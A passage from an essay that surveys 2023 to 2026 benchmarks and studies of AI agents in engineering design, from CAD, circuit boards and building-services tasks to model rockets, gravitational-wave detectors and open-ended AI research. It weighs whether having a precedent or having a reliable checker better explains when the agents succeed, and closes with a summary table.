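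An agent that learned nothing from the simulator could produce the same 1/n pattern. If it drew each design at random from the same source, the nth design would have a 1/n chance of being the best so far, ignoring ties. But *Frontier-Eng* also found that long runs were still crucial for difficult improvements when the total number of rounds was fixed. With random draws, one run of 100 rounds would be no better than ten runs of 10, so this is some evidence that the agents built on their earlier results.

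*PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent now beats the starting design on 46 of these 47 tasks. This is a low standard where the starting design is crude, as in the battery task, which starts with a constant charging current.

### The work of a professional engineer

Han and colleagues at Google wrote a much harder test, whose name stands for "Physical-Engineering's Last Exam". Its 85 assignments in civil, structural, electrical and mechanical engineering are the kind of work a firm could bill to a client. For each one, the agent receives a project folder with an average of 61 files, which can include drawings, spreadsheets, emails and superseded revisions. It has to produce finished documents or drawings.

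In one assignment, the agent has to check part of a cost estimate against drainage plans and write a memo with the corrected subtotal, $1,303,717.70. In another, it gets a 3D model of a hall containing 128 equipment cabinets and has to route cable trays, power lines, cooling pipes and sprinklers through the ceiling space so that everything gets what it needs, nothing collides and the routes are short.

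Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 14 models, with an average score of 50.6 percent, and took about an hour and $17 per task. On 44 of the tasks, the score is the weighted share of criteria that the documents meet, as judged by another LLM, so the average isn't the share of tasks it finished. An agent could meet most of the criteria and still put the wrong total in the memo.

The score also depends on how the researchers built the other 41 assignments. Practicing engineers wrote the briefs, and an AI system then built each assignment and redesigned it repeatedly until an agent running Claude Opus 5 no longer did very well on it. Engineers then checked the assignments and made some harder. This procedure keeps scores low for models about as capable as Opus 5, so the 50.6 percent doesn't measure the share of ordinary engineering work that AI can do. The test is better for comparing models.

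Nearly all of this work is normal design in Vincenti's sense. Engineers have sized electrical feeders and steel roof decks many thousands of times, and legal codes set out most of the rules, so a lack of precedents is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores. The length of the assignments is a more plausible reason, because overlooking a single revision can introduce errors into everything that depends on it.

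*EngiWorld* (2026) includes tasks that require an agent to carry a design through several programs in a prescribed order. Across all models, only 6 of 168 runs on these tasks succeeded. For four of the tasks, the researchers also kept the engineering goal but let the agent choose its own software and order of work, and checked only the final design. All 28 runs with the prescribed steps failed, while 13 of the 28 runs without them succeeded. On these four tasks, the agents could often do the engineering but couldn't move the work correctly between programs.

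In the same study, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same when they worked by typing commands (48.6 and 47.9), but they scored 40.5 and 28.6 when they had to click through menus and windows. Trouble handling the software doesn't explain every failure, though. On the tasks that required an optimized design, most runs scored zero, and only these two models achieved a full score.

### Parts that only look right

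Engineers draw most mechanical parts with computer-aided design (CAD) software, and LLMs can produce CAD files by writing code. Judging these designs by appearance is risky, because a chair that looks nothing like the reference design may still be good to sit on, and a near-perfect copy may tip over or be impossible to assemble.

Newer tests therefore check how a part would function. *CADEngBench* (2026) tests whether a part meets its requirements, changes correctly when somebody edits a dimension, responds to loads as the reference part does and connects properly to other parts. Current models struggled most with functional edits and precise assembly. No system has yet mastered the 17 tasks in *CAD-bench*, which range from simple solids to screw threads that must fit together and gear trains that must turn in a physics simulation.

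Engineering Bench's *CAD track · public leaderboard*, a small independent project, calculates the stress in each steel part under load. The stress may not exceed about 167 megapascals, because the steel starts to deform permanently at 250 and a part needs a safety factor of 1.5. No model on the leaderboard has passed the two hardest levels, which involve optimizing a part and assembling several parts.

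CADCoder, a model specialized in writing CAD code, is an extreme example of the gap between how a design looks and how well it works. In a test on 40 designs, 39 of its programs ran and produced a valid shape, but only 2 behaved correctly when the testers changed the dimensions, and only 1 passed every check. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, passed every check on 22 designs.

Across the models in that test, 20 of 60 designs passed when the request was detailed, compared with 1 of 60 when it was vague. This supports the suggestion, made in the online discussion of Howard's interview, that many failures come from information the engineer never wrote down. But missing detail doesn't explain all the failures, since two-thirds of the designs failed even when the request was detailed.

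Circuit boards can be misleading in the same way. In *EDA Bench*, agents use KiCad, a free design program, to reconstruct 35 boards from public open-hardware projects. An agent can produce a valid file with a plausible-looking board that doesn't do what the original does electrically. Because the originals are public, these failures are also weak evidence about how agents handle novel designs.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its examples of the model's computer skills included a video of Astra laying out a circuit board in KiCad. Quilter, which sells competing software, called this the strongest result of its kind that any lab had shown in electronics, but noted that OpenAI had published no benchmark results for circuit boards. One successful layout is evidence of capability, but it doesn't show how often Astra would succeed or whether the board would work once built.

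### From a file to an object

Christian Keil created a test called LuxoBench, in which he asked Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6 to help him build an interactive desk lamp. In his essay *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Keil (2026) concluded that the models by themselves are "still not quite ready" for serious hardware engineering. He nevertheless expects superhuman hardware engineers soon, perhaps very soon, and reports steady improvement on LuxoBench and two other hardware design tests, CAD Arena and EE Bench.

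Keil thinks much of the difficulty will remain even when models can reliably produce a correct design, because information gets lost between the computer and the physical world. A machinist who receives a CAD file still has to choose the block of metal, the way to hold it, the tools and the order of the cuts. These choices affect how closely the finished part matches the file.

Small deviations can also add up, so an assembly may not fit even when every part meets its drawing. Suppose ten plates are stacked, and each may be up to 0.1 millimetres too thick or too thin. In the worst case, the stack is off by 1 millimetre. If the errors are random and independent, the stack's typical error is only about 3.2 times that of one plate, because the thick and thin plates partly cancel out. But if the same worn tool cut all ten, their errors go in the same direction, and the stack's error is ten times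 that of one plate.

No drawing or textbook records how worn that tool is. Like the additive in the valve's rubber seal, the wear is an arbitrary fact that an AI system can't infer from training data. A person or a robot can find out by measuring the first few plates, so the wear is usually easier to deal with than the additive.

A hobbyist's online report describes a complete cycle of designing, building and testing. He had Claude Opus 4.8 design a circuit that shows a picture on a monitor, using only simple logic chips of a type that dates from the 1960s. He worked out the wiring layout himself and paid a manufacturer $6 to make the board. The circuit worked after he soldered on an extra wire to fix one error that nobody had caught.

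Another participant was less impressed, because there are practically endless books, videos and blog posts about these chips. He expected trouble with parts that don't have 60 years of free documentation, which is a practical form of premise 2. The hobbyist's board can't settle this, because its chips are so well documented. It does show how little effort the final check can take. The hobbyist needed only one piece of wire to fix an error that would have ruined a product shipped without testing.

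### Training against a simulator

A developer can also use a simulator to train a model before anyone gives it a task. *LLMs for Engineering* (2025) tried this with high-powered model rockets. The researcher connected LLMs to RocketPy, a program that calculates a rocket's flight in detail, and gave them design tasks inspired by the Spaceport America Cup, a student rocketry competition. The rockets had to either reach a target altitude or land at a precise spot, and they had to be strong enough and not too expensive.

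The leading LLMs of the time contained a good deal of knowledge about rockets, but had difficulty improving their designs using simulation results and ended up performing worse than human experts. The researcher then used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters. The model generated designs, the simulator scored them, and the training program adjusted the model's parameters to favor higher-scoring designs. This model outperformed both the leading LLMs and the human experts.

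The result counts against the data half of premise 3, because the simulator produced the training data for these tasks, so the data didn't have to exist beforehand. But the comparison covers only what the simulator can score. A flight simulator works from the properties somebody enters, so it won't account for a crooked fin or a badly packed parachute unless the user adds those possibilities. The human experts may have known how to guard against such problems, but the test didn't score that.

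Training also can't correct the simulator's errors. If the simulator slightly underestimates drag at high speed, a model trained on thousands of simulated flights will learn to design rockets that fall short of the target altitude in reality. This is a minor concern for model rockets, since their aerodynamics are well understood and test flights are cheap. For the rocket valve, nobody could simulate the propellant's effect on the seal before the soak tests were done. After that, the same method might help to design the rest of the valve.

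Some LLMs have improved designs using feedback, so the finding that they can't is not true in general. In EngDesign, o3 did much better after several rounds of feedback, and the agents in *Frontier-Eng* kept finding improvements, though more and more slowly.

### Layouts nobody had drawn

Some of the most unfamiliar designs have come from search programs that don't imitate earlier designs. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) describes a program that searched for better detectors of gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space caused by events such as the collision of two black holes. Existing detectors split a laser beam, send the two halves along arms several kilometres long, and compare them when they return. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by far less than the width of an atomic nucleus, so the arrangement of mirrors and lasers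 must be extremely sensitive.

The number of possible arrangements is enormous, and most of the choices are discrete, such as whether to include a mirror. A program would have to try the arrangements one by one, so the researchers made most of the choices continuous. For example, a mirror that reflects no light has the same effect as no mirror, so the program can start with mirrors in many possible places and gradually adjust how much each one reflects. At every step, a simulator shows whether the change made the detector more sensitive.

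The search found 50 layouts that the simulator rated as better than existing designs. The researchers then removed components that contributed little, which made it easier to see how the rest worked. Some layouts relied on known physical effects, while others used ideas that, according to the paper, no human researcher had explored.

This is strong evidence against the general claim that machines can't find unprecedented designs. It is weaker evidence against premise 2, which concerns learned systems, because the program found new layouts by calculating what each one would do rather than by drawing on training data. An LLM that can write and run such a program could use the same method, so the limits of its own training would matter less.

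The paper gives three conditions for this kind of search to succeed: a very large space of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clearly defined goal. Gravitational-wave detectors meet all three. Physicists know the equations for light, mirrors and lasers well, and the layouts use familiar components. The valve's body and spring would also meet the conditions, but its seal wouldn't.

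The layouts exist only in simulation. A full-size detector costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so nobody can build all 50 and compare them. A design that is excellent in theory may also be too hard to align, or too sensitive to vibrations the simulator left out.

An earlier search of this kind did lead to working hardware, a small radio antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission. Engineers used an evolutionary program that repeatedly altered and combined candidate shapes and kept the ones that did best in simulation. The result looked like a bent paper clip, unlike anything an antenna designer would normally draw. The engineers built it and measured its performance on the ground, and it flew on three small satellites in 2006. As with the detectors, the program found a new shape using known physics, and here a cheap physical test was also available.

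### Software with a precedent and research without one

Software developers can often give an AI agent both a precedent and a good checker. In July 2026, AI agents completed a very large task, porting Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. The existing version of Bun defined what each part of the new one had to do, and a test suite could check whether it did. Howard explained Claude's C compiler as a translation of existing compilers, and that fits Bun even better because the whole task was translation.

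*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work with neither advantage. It used two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each paper, but not its methods or findings, and was asked to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 for using the model, additional computing for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper.

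The agents did all the engineering without human help. They wrote the code, ran the experiments and produced complete papers. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They said that the choices of data and experiments were unprincipled and that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

The agents' initial ideas closely resembled the original authors' ideas, so the ideas were not the problem. But the agents tested them on small datasets assembled by hand or generated artificially, and presented the negative results as an important finding. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterward. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

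The researchers also told the agents to have other AI systems review their work as a rough check. Over dozens of rounds, none of these reviews recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human reviewers found later, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats to the paper instead of designing a better experiment. Each new version had the same basic faults as the last, so more checking didn't help.

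The study covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the papers were too poor for either to matter much. They also repeated the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the same failures appeared, though newer models may do better.

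These tasks are in AI research, not hardware engineering, but they resemble the early stages of radical design, when nobody can yet say exactly what a good result would be. Whittle had to decide which engine to attempt, which experiments would show whether it could work, and when to abandon a bad combustion chamber. The agents were worst at such decisions. Most engineering benchmarks don't test them, because the designers have already chosen the goal and built the checker.

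### Precedents, checkers and results

These cases don't fit a simple version of premise 2. Agents failed at many tasks with close precedents, such as routine building services and copies of public circuit boards, while search programs found unprecedented detector layouts. Success depended at least as much on whether the system had a fast, reliable checker and could use its feedback as on precedent.

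However, the cases are not a fair sample of engineering. People who write benchmarks look for tasks that current models fail, and people who announce discoveries leave out most of the searches that found nothing. The tasks also differ in length, software and amount of information, so differences in their scores may have little to do with how much precedent each task had. A clean test would give the same agent two versions of a task that differed only in how familiar the physics was.

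In none of these cases did an LLM design a physical device that had no close precedent and worked when somebody built it. Such a result would be the strongest evidence against the argument. Its absence is only weak evidence for a bound, because the models closest to being able to do this are a few months old, and designing, making and testing new hardware often takes years.

| Case | Nearest precedent | What checked the result | Outcome | Built and working? |
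|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngDesign tasks | Mostly close | Simulators for each field | o3 passed 34%, and almost 60% of a subset after ten rounds | Simulated only |
| Improving a working design | Very close, since the agent starts from one | Fixed simulators and tests | Best agent beat the starting design on 46 of 47 tasks | Code ran; physical designs simulated only |
| Professional assignments | Close | Written criteria, an LLM judge and checking programs | Best average score 50.6%, with partial credit | No |
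| CAD parts | Close | Checks of shape, loads and movement | Many looked right but failed; hardest levels unsolved | Simulated only |
| Hobbyist's display circuit | Very close | The finished board | One error, repaired with a wire | Yes |
| Model rockets | Close | Flight simulator | Specially trained model beat human experts | Simulated only |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | Familiar components, new layouts | Optical simulator | 50 layouts rated better than existing ones | Simulated only |
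| NASA antenna | Familiar physics, new shape | Simulator, then measurements | Met the mission's needs | Yes, in orbit |
| Open-ended AI research | None for the findings | AI reviews, then the original authors | Both papers rejected | Experiments ran, but the research failed |
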